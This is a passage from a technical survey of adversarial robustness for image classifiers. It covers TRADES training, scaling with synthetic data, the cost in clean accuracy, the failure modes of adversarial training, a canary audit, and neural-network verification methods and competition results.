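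### TRADES and its weight

Training only on attacked images gives the network no direct reason to do well on clean ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduces TRADES, which handles the two aims separately. It starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of unmodified images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a change within the perturbation budget can make it misclassify. The TRADES network on RobustBench has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error is therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error is at least 31.84%, the difference between the two accuracies.

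The training loss has a term for each kind of error:

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. In the second, $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. This term penalises any change in the output within the ball, which pushes the class boundaries away from the training images. It doesn't use the correct label.

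The weight β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. If β is extremely large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives the same probabilities for every picture, which is perfectly stable but cannot tell one class from another. Between these extremes, a higher β should lower clean accuracy and raise accuracy under attack.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

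| Accuracy | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
| Under AutoAttack | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

Raising the weight over this range lowers this network's clean accuracy by about two points, as expected, but accuracy under attack hardly changes and is lowest at the highest weight. Wu and colleagues chose a weight of 3, although the difference of 0.09 points from the result at 2 is too small to be meaningful on 10,000 images. They cite earlier work that found 5 best for a different architecture, so it is worth trying several values, starting low. Those trials also need a gradient-free attack, because *Auto-ART* reports that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings.

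### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress since 2018 has come with more training images and larger networks. The table lists some of these advances on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, with accuracies in per cent. WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers after the name give depth and width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Best known under attack |
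|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
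| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Several things change from row to row, but other entries show that extra data and larger networks each help when the other stays the same. The method behind the 2020 row also has an entry for the same architecture trained without extra images. That network has 57.14% accuracy under attack, almost nine points less than the one in the table. The method behind the 2021 row has entries for three architectures, all trained with 100 million synthetic images. The smallest reaches 58.50%, a medium-sized one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%.

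The synthetic images come from generative models, mostly diffusion models, and their quality matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on synthetic images alone, and it still reached 71.7%.

The 2024 entry was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026, but Wu and colleagues report a higher score, 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy, for a large vision transformer that also trained on synthetic images. The leaderboard doesn't list that network, so there is no corrected score from an adaptive attack to compare with theirs.

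#### How far scale can go

To predict what more scale would bring, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images.

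The formula predicted the loss well on two sets of synthetic images that weren't used to fit it. It also implied that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their amount of data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with as much computation as the previous 267-million-weight WideResNet, scored about one point higher under AutoAttack.

The study predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The best network in the study took over $10^{21}$. Experiments of that size can't support a reliable prediction so many orders of magnitude away, and these cover only one family of networks and one training method. The estimate gives more reason to think that scaling up the 2024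 method is a poor plan than to think that 90% is a real limit.

#### Images that people get wrong too

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by having three team members and GPT-4 label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would average 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

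The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

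Tramèr and colleagues changed images by more than 8/255 in all their examples of altered labels, but here about 7% of the test images no longer fit their original label after changes within that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. The usual benchmark therefore becomes less fair to networks as they improve.

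The exact numbers are uncertain. The panel had only three colleagues, who saw the clean pictures after the attacked ones, so some of the difference may be due to practice. The researchers also screened only images that the network got wrong, so removing the invalid ones could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 others may be invalid too, in which case the network was marked correct for keeping a label that no longer fitted. The match between 90.46% and the plateau is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence, because both estimates are so rough.

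### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images. The WideResNet that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of these images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss in July 2026 by comparing all 186 robust networks on RobustBench with the best ordinary network. That network may have a quite different design and more training data, so Bunzel also compared the robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture, where published figures exist. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

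| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same architecture | Ten most robust: gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 7.92 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 4.04 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 13.96 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

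The column for the same architecture is the best guide to the loss caused by the training itself, but its first three rows cover only 41, 9 and 10 networks. Bunzel's broader comparison uses related architectures where the same one isn't available, and about half of its matches are approximations of this kind. The averages also mix training methods. The largest loss in the first row, 54.77 points, comes from a network trained on provable bounds rather than on attacks.

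Newer adversarially trained networks lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reaches 93.68%, while WideResNets with ordinary training reach about 95% to 96%. But the adversarially trained network also learned from 300 million extra images that the ordinary ones didn't have, so the gap of about two points probably understates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. The loss is still large on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, even the ten most robust networks are 21 points behind the best ordinary one.

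A loss of this size is often worth accepting if attackers can reach the classifier, because an ordinary network's accuracy under attack is close to zero. Adversarial training mostly adds errors when the only threat is slight random noise, as Zhang and colleagues' results on probabilistic robustness showed.

### How adversarial training fails

#### One-step attacks during training

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method reduces the total to two gradient passes per update, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets this produces no robustness against PGD. A one-step attack makes a narrow, predictable kind of change, and the network learns to recognise that change instead of becoming stable throughout the ball. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear, so one step finds much the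 same examples as PGD.

A tester who also uses a one-step attack will not see this failure. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that used one-step attacks for both training and testing and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. A budget of 0.5 is enough to make every picture plain grey, so the true robust accuracy with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.

Accuracy normally falls somewhat as attacks get stronger. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step PGD and measured 56.96% accuracy under the one-step attack, 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. A network that scores well under the one-step attack but near zero under 20-step PGD has the one-step problem. Fast training can work with precautions. RobustBench lists two small networks from papers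 on fast adversarial training at 43.21% and 43.93%, almost as high as the score of the much larger network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.

#### Gains that shrink under stronger attacks

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested modules that rescale or suppress some of a network's internal activations. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of their ResNet-18 without a module, with an earlier module called CIFS, and with their own module, A3.

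| Network | Clean | One step | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04 | 56.96 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| With CIFS | 80.62 | 57.34 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| With A3 | 84.37 | 62.43 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

CIFS raises accuracy by two points under PGD but lowers it slightly under AutoAttack. A3 raises it by 9.5 points under PGD and only 3 under AutoAttack. Its designers kept it differentiable to avoid gradient masking, and the 3-point gain may well be real. But the gap in accuracy between the two attacks has grown from about 5 points to more than 11, which suggests that A3 hinders PGD more than it improves robustness. An adaptive attack on A3 would be the natural next test.

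#### Overfitting to the training images

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust around its training images than around new ones. In this problem, called robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training set but stalls or falls on held-out images. It can go undetected if test accuracy is measured only on clean images.

Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer for the same time with different mixtures of original and synthetic images, and tested it with 40-step PGD. With only the original CIFAR-10 training images, its accuracy was 77.16% on clean test images and 56.85% under attack. With 90% synthetic images, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, to which vision transformers are especially prone on small datasets. The experiment doesn't separate overfitting from the general benefit of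 more varied data, but adding synthetic images is the remedy in either case.

When more data is not available, a developer can stop training early. Wu and colleagues describe a common procedure in which developers set aside 1,024 training images, attack them after every pass through the data, and keep the version of the network that does best. Label smoothing may also help. It replaces the 100% target for the correct class with a lower one, such as 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence that hard labels, which keep the 100% target, often lead to robust overfitting. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, which already used plenty of synthetic images, smoothing added only about half a point.

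#### Changes outside the training threat model

Adversarial training uses only perturbations from one norm ball, and robustness to those may not extend to others. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 never changes any pixel value by more than 8/255. The usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half the full range, about 16 times as much.

Adversarial training can even make larger changes of other kinds more harmful. PGD training lowered the accuracy of one of Yan and colleagues' SVHN networks by about five points on blurred, rotated and otherwise transformed images. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on adversarial examples coped better with changes in structure but not with changes in colour. This weakness can only be noticed by testing on changes that the training did not include, so a developer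 who expects several kinds of change needs to test each one separately and, if necessary, train on it.

### The canary audit

All the accuracies so far are averages over a test set, and an average can hide images that are very easy to attack. To find such images, Jung and Szyller borrowed an idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and check what the trained model reveals about them.

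#### How the audit works

The audit needs a reference network, trained in the normal way for the defence in question. For each training image that this network gets right, the auditor notes the wrong class with the highest score and computes

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1,$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin over that class. If the margin were linear in the pixel values, this would be its lowest value within the budget, for the same reason that the fast gradient sign method would be the best attack. A low score therefore marks an image that is probably easy to push across the class boundary.

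For the main experiment on CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller took the 500 images with the lowest scores, 1% of the training set, and replaced their labels with the wrong class. They then trained a new network on the altered data. A relabeled image, or canary, counts as learned if the new network gives it the wrong label. For each learned canary, they used a 20-step PGD attack to try to bring back the original label with a perturbation of at most 8/255.

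The table shows results, in per cent, for three forms of adversarial training. MART puts more weight on images the network misclassifies. Ordinary attack success is the share of correctly classified test images that PGD makes the network misclassify. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries flipped back | All canaries learned and flipped back |
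|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 | 61.4 |
| MART | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 | 71.4 |
| TRADES | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 | 63.0 |

An attack with half the usual budget flipped back 61% of the first network's learned canaries. In two more training runs with different random seeds, an attack with the full budget flipped back 88% to 89%. The rate was about 90% with each of three different reference networks, even though any two of them agreed on only about a quarter of the canaries. The effect also appears on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

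#### The certified networks

Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. Randomised smoothing bases its answer on many noisy copies of a picture, and CROWN-IBP trains the network on provable bounds. With 1% canaries, attacks flipped back 26.92% of the learned canaries for smoothing and 31.71% for CROWN-IBP, compared with ordinary attack success rates of 8.25% and 15.25%.

No attack changed an answer within a canary's certified radius, the distance over which the method guarantees that the network's answer stays the same. But the radii were much smaller for canaries than for regular images. For smoothing, the average $\ell_2$ radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for regular images. For CROWN-IBP, the $\ell_\infty$ radii were 0.0090 and 0.0459, and about 4.6% of the audited canaries had a radius of zero.

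The network's answer on a learned canary is wrong, so a large certified radius there would guarantee the wrong answer for more pictures. A small radius is, if anything, better, though Jung and Szyller present the small radii as places where the guarantee is weak.

#### What the flipped canaries mean

The figures of 36.82% and 91.10% measure different things, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean that the standard test misses most of the network's weaknesses. Jung and Szyller do conclude that the audit reveals failures which the standard test hides. In the standard test, the attack pushes a correct answer towards a wrong one, whereas in the audit it pushes a wrong answer back to the correct one, on an image chosen because it lies near a class boundary. One would expect that wrong answer to be unstable, because the rest of the training set teaches the network the correct label for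 similar pictures.

An experiment in the study's appendix tests this. For each canary, Jung and Szyller found an ordinary training image of the same class with a similar score, and left its label unchanged. The network still misclassified 119 of these 500 controls as the class that the reference network had ranked second. The attack restored the correct label for 118 of the 119 (99.16%), with an average change of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. The high recovery rate therefore doesn't depend on planting wrong labels, since wrong answers near a boundary are easy to reverse whether or not the network has memorised them.

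Memorisation, in fact, makes them harder to reverse. In another experiment, the researchers put several copies of each canary into the training data.

| Copies of each canary | Canaries learned (%) | Learned canaries flipped back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 65.88 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 65.60 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 47.60 |
| 10 | 60.2 | 35.88 |

The attack could undo fewer of the wrong labels when the network had learned them more firmly. The same effect may explain part of the difference between training methods. TRADES looks far better than Mądry and colleagues' method if one counts only learned canaries, but the TRADES network learned 98% of its 500 canaries, while the other network learned only 67% of a separate set of 500. As a share of all 500, the two results are almost equal.

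The evidence therefore suggests that the network's wrong answers on borderline images are unstable, not that its correct answers have a hidden weakness. Ordinary evaluation already catches many of these images, because misclassifying them before any attack lowers clean accuracy. A more direct test would attack borderline images that the network classifies correctly, without changing their labels, and measure how often it then gets them wrong.

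The audit also has practical drawbacks. It requires training a new network on partly false labels, which lowered clean accuracy from 84.22% to 81.16% in the main experiment, so the network being tested is not one that anyone would use. The score $s(x)$ may be the most useful part. It took 26 seconds to compute for all 50,000 training images, and it gives a developer a list of fragile images to attack and inspect without retraining.

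## Proving robustness by bounding the network's outputs

A verifier can prove an image robust by computing a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball and showing that the bound is positive. If the bound is zero or negative, the image remains undecided, because the true minimum of the margin may still be positive. Better verifiers compute bounds closer to the true minimum, but they usually need more computation.

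A toy network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods differ. Its two hidden neurons compute $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Each result passes through the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which most image classifiers use in some form, and the margin is

$$m(x) = 1.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The "image" is the point (1, 0), where the margin is 1.5, and each input may move by up to ε. The two ReLU values can never differ by more than $z_1$ and $z_2$ do, and $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$, so the margin cannot fall below $1.5 - 2\varepsilon$. For budgets up to 1, moving $x_2$ to $-\varepsilon$ and leaving $x_1$ alone reaches exactly that value. The point is therefore robust for every budget below 0.75. Nobody can find such an argument by hand for a network with a million weights, so a verifier needs a mechanical procedure. (With ten classes,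 it bounds nine differences like this one, one for each wrong class.)

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The lowest possible value of $z$ is

$$\underline{z} = b + \sum_j \big(\max(w_j, 0)\, l_j + \min(w_j, 0)\, u_j\big),$$

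because the worst case sets each input with a positive weight to its lowest value and each input with a negative weight to its highest. Exchanging $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the upper end. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the range.

For the toy network with a budget of 0.5, $x_1$ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and $x_2$ from −0.5 to 0.5. Both hidden neurons then run from 0 to 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The lowest margin the intervals allow is $1.5 + 0 - 2 = -0.5$, so they do not prove robustness, although the true minimum is 0.5. For budgets up to 0.5, the interval bound is $1.5 - 4\varepsilon$, which is positive only below 0.375, half of the true limit.

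The ranges of the two neurons are each correct, but the bound combines values that cannot occur together. The first neuron is 0 only when $x_1$ is 0.5, and the second is 2 only when $x_1$ is 1.5. The intervals do not capture that both neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer, and with ordinary training the final range is usually too wide to be useful. However, the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

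### Linear bounds

CROWN and related methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs by bounding its value between two linear functions of the inputs, rather than between two numbers.

Only the ReLUs need approximating. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values that can enter one. If $l \ge 0$, the output equals $z$, and if $u \le 0$, the output is 0. Both cases are exactly linear. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

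$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower bounding line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper bounding line, until only the inputs remain. This gives a bound of the form $m(x) \ge c_0 + c \cdot x$. The lowest value of this bound over the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ is $c_0 + c \cdot x_0 - \varepsilon \|c\|_1$.

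With a budget of 0.5, both hidden neurons of the toy network are stable, so the margin is exactly $1.5 + (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 1.5 + 2x_2$. The $x_1$ terms, which loosened the interval bound, cancel, giving a lower bound of 0.5. Linear bounds therefore prove the point robust, which interval bounds could not do.

With a budget of 0.6, both neurons run from −0.2 to 2.2 and are unstable. Taking $\alpha = 1$ for the first and the upper line for the second gives

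$$m(x) \ge 1.317 + 0.083\,x_1 + 1.917\,x_2,$$

which is at least 0.2 throughout the ball. The true minimum is 0.3, so the bound is no longer exact, but it still suffices. With a budget of 0.7, the same calculation gives −0.1 and fails, although the true minimum is 0.1.

The slope α can take any value from 0 to 1 and still give a valid bound. For the toy network, $\alpha = 1$ proves robustness for all budgets up to 0.667, and choosing the best slope for each budget extends this to 0.683. The gain is small here, but a real network can have thousands of unstable neurons, each with its own slope. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Stopping the ascent early still gives a valid bound, though it may be looser.

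### Branch and bound

Unstable neurons are the only source of looseness in the toy network's linear bounds. A verifier can remove one by considering its two cases separately. With a budget of 0.7, splitting on the second neuron gives:

- If $z_2 < 0$, its ReLU is 0, and the margin is at least 1.5.
- If $z_2 \ge 0$, its ReLU is exactly $z_2$. With $\alpha = 1$ for the other neuron, the margin is at least $1.5 + 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1.

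Every point in the ball falls under one of the two cases, and both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole ball. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise, test the point where the bound is lowest. If the network really errs there, stop with a counterexample.
3. Split the problem in two, usually on an unstable neuron.
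4. Bound each part, and discard those with a positive bound.
5. Repeat with the remaining parts until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

With a budget of 0.8, the case $z_2 \ge 0$ has a lower bound of −0.1, reached at $x_2 = -0.8$. The network's actual margin at (1, −0.8) is also $1.5 + 0.2 - 1.8 = -0.1$, so this point is a counterexample. An attack would have found it faster, because the slope of the margin at the original point is 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, so a single gradient-sign step leads to (1, −0.8).

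| Budget ε | True minimum | Interval bound | Linear bound, α = 1 | After one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

A split also adds a constraint that can tighten the bound. In the part where $z_2 \ge 0$, the margin is at least $m(x) - \beta z_2$ for any $\beta \ge 0$, and this multiplier is the β in α,β-CROWN. The expression is easy to minimise over the whole ball, and the verifier can choose the β that gives the highest minimum. In the toy network, β = 0 is the best choice. α,β-CROWN also adds linear constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states.

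Verifiers can also split the inputs. At a budget of 0.5, even interval bounds succeed if the verifier cuts the range of $x_1$ into four equal pieces, which gives a lower bound of 0.25 on each. Two pieces are not enough, because the lower bound on each is 0. Cruder bounds are quicker to compute but need more pieces. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as one competition benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, which has five. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, halving every range once would give $2^{3072}$ pieces, so verifiers for images mostly split on neurons.

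Splitting on neurons can also become impractical, since $n$ unstable neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. The difficulty of verification depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks to contain more unstable neurons while giving the same outputs, which makes them harder to verify without changing their robustness.

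### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Intervals and linear bounds are sound, but without splitting they are incomplete, because they may return "unknown" however long they run. Branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks. After enough splits, no neuron is unstable, and each remaining part is a linear problem that the verifier can solve exactly.

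Some complete verifiers use a general-purpose solver for the whole problem instead. Tjeng and colleagues got their exact MNIST results with a program that represents each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses a mixed-integer solver for the search. α,β-CROWN does the same for small networks, after tightening the ranges with linear bounds.

A complete verifier is of little use unless it is also sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* defines a complete verifier as one that declares every true property true. By that definition, PGD becomes a complete verifier if we declare an image robust whenever PGD finds no adversarial example, since PGD never finds one for a robust image. But this verifier is unsound, because it also declares many vulnerable images robust.

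### How far verifiers reach

For the 2026 competition, the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost, most of which had a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, it solved 2,575, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 between the two years, so the increase does not measure progress.

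The 94% overstates α,β-CROWN's performance on image classifiers. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers with 30 inputs. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven image benchmarks, which contain 199 of the 209 instances it failed to solve. It solved 78% of the instances in these seven benchmarks and 99.6% of all the others. Time limits marked "about" are averages.

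| Benchmark | Weights | Budget ε ($\ell_\infty$) | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | not given | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | not given | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training | not given | 1/255 to 8/255 | about 360 s | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
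| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | not given | about 30 s | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | not given | about 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow changes to only a single pixel, which keeps most neurons stable, although others cover all 150,528 input values. Transformers are hard to verify because their attention layers involve operations that are much harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The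 benchmark's designers had already made these transformers shallow and narrow, and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one.

No tool proved robustness for any traffic-sign instance. The networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, so a small change in the input can switch a neuron from one value to the other. The perturbation budgets, presumably in brightness steps out of 255, go well above the usual 8, and most of the instances have counterexamples.

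Because the designers selected many of these images for difficulty, the success rates are not certified accuracies. More representative figures are available for the certified-training benchmark. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the next table gives the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie, from the certified accuracy to the certified accuracy plus the timeouts. Figures are in per cent.

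| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
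| | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven. When this uncertainty is larger than the difference between two training methods, a developer cannot tell which is better. The 2,994 runs that timed out across all six networks would take almost 35 days one after another. These figures support Ladner and colleagues' description of complete verification as a major bottleneck for certified training.

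Results from SuperSimple, a simple tool that does no splitting, suggest that splitting matters greatly on hard instances but very little on easy ones. SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and gives up if all three fail. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the certified-training benchmark it also matched α,β-CROWN's 11 counterexamples and again proved no instances. The comparison is a little unfair to the simple bounds, because the CIFAR-100 selection excluded images that CROWN certifies and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a malware benchmark with no apparent handicap of this kind, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

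Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it combines most of the techniques described above. The organisers judged none of its answers wrong, while eight other tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer they judged wrong. This is encouraging, although competition results are a weak test of soundness.

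### When "proved" is wrong

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a claim that the specification fails counts as correct if it comes with a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, and any tool that declared the case safe despite a valid counterexample loses 150. If nobody finds a counterexample, a "safe" answer earns 10 points even without a proof.

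SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, spreads sample points evenly through the allowed region and then searches from the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds contains no violation, it reports "safe". This isn't a proof, because the true range may be wider, and the tool's own description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

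In the 2025 competition, SobolBox gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers, the most of any tool; NeuralSAT was next with 5. The organisers still credited SobolBox with 1,122 correct "safe" answers, more than the genuine verifier PyRAT earned. They then recounted, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth. This raised SobolBox's errors by 382, to 437, and lowered its credited "safe" answers by the same number. Some of those 382 answers may be correct under the exact specification, which is slightly less strict than the one with the tolerance, but SobolBox had no proof of any of them.

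The toy network shows how sampling can miss errors. With a budget of 0.8, the network is wrong on only about 2% of the ball, a thin strip along one edge. Twenty random points would all miss that strip about 65% of the time. SobolBox uses a much more sophisticated search than random sampling, but it also must search many more dimensions.

#### Counterexamples planted in advance

A better test of soundness uses cases where somebody already knows that the specification is false. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to contain such cases. The inputs are random lists of 10 to 75 numbers, not real pictures. For each network, the researchers chose ten inputs and picked a point near a corner of the ball around each one, which the network was to misclassify. They then trained it with two aims:

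- The network should give the planted point a wrong label, but only just. A large error would make the point easy for attacks to find.
- The network should withstand PGD everywhere else in the ball. To keep earlier gains, the training reuses the attacked inputs from the last 300 rounds. In the networks tested without this memory, no planted point stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked every case with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded those that either attack could break. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained. On the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth away from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

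Three established verifiers wrongly declared some of these cases safe. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for all nine cases with hidden counterexamples on one network when splitting on neurons. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of 30 cases on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could handle the transformers, where most of the 2023 version's errors occurred.

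α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because they use the same library to compute bounds. It assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer, which averages neighbouring values, never overlap, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code, although competitions rely on comparing tools to expose errors.

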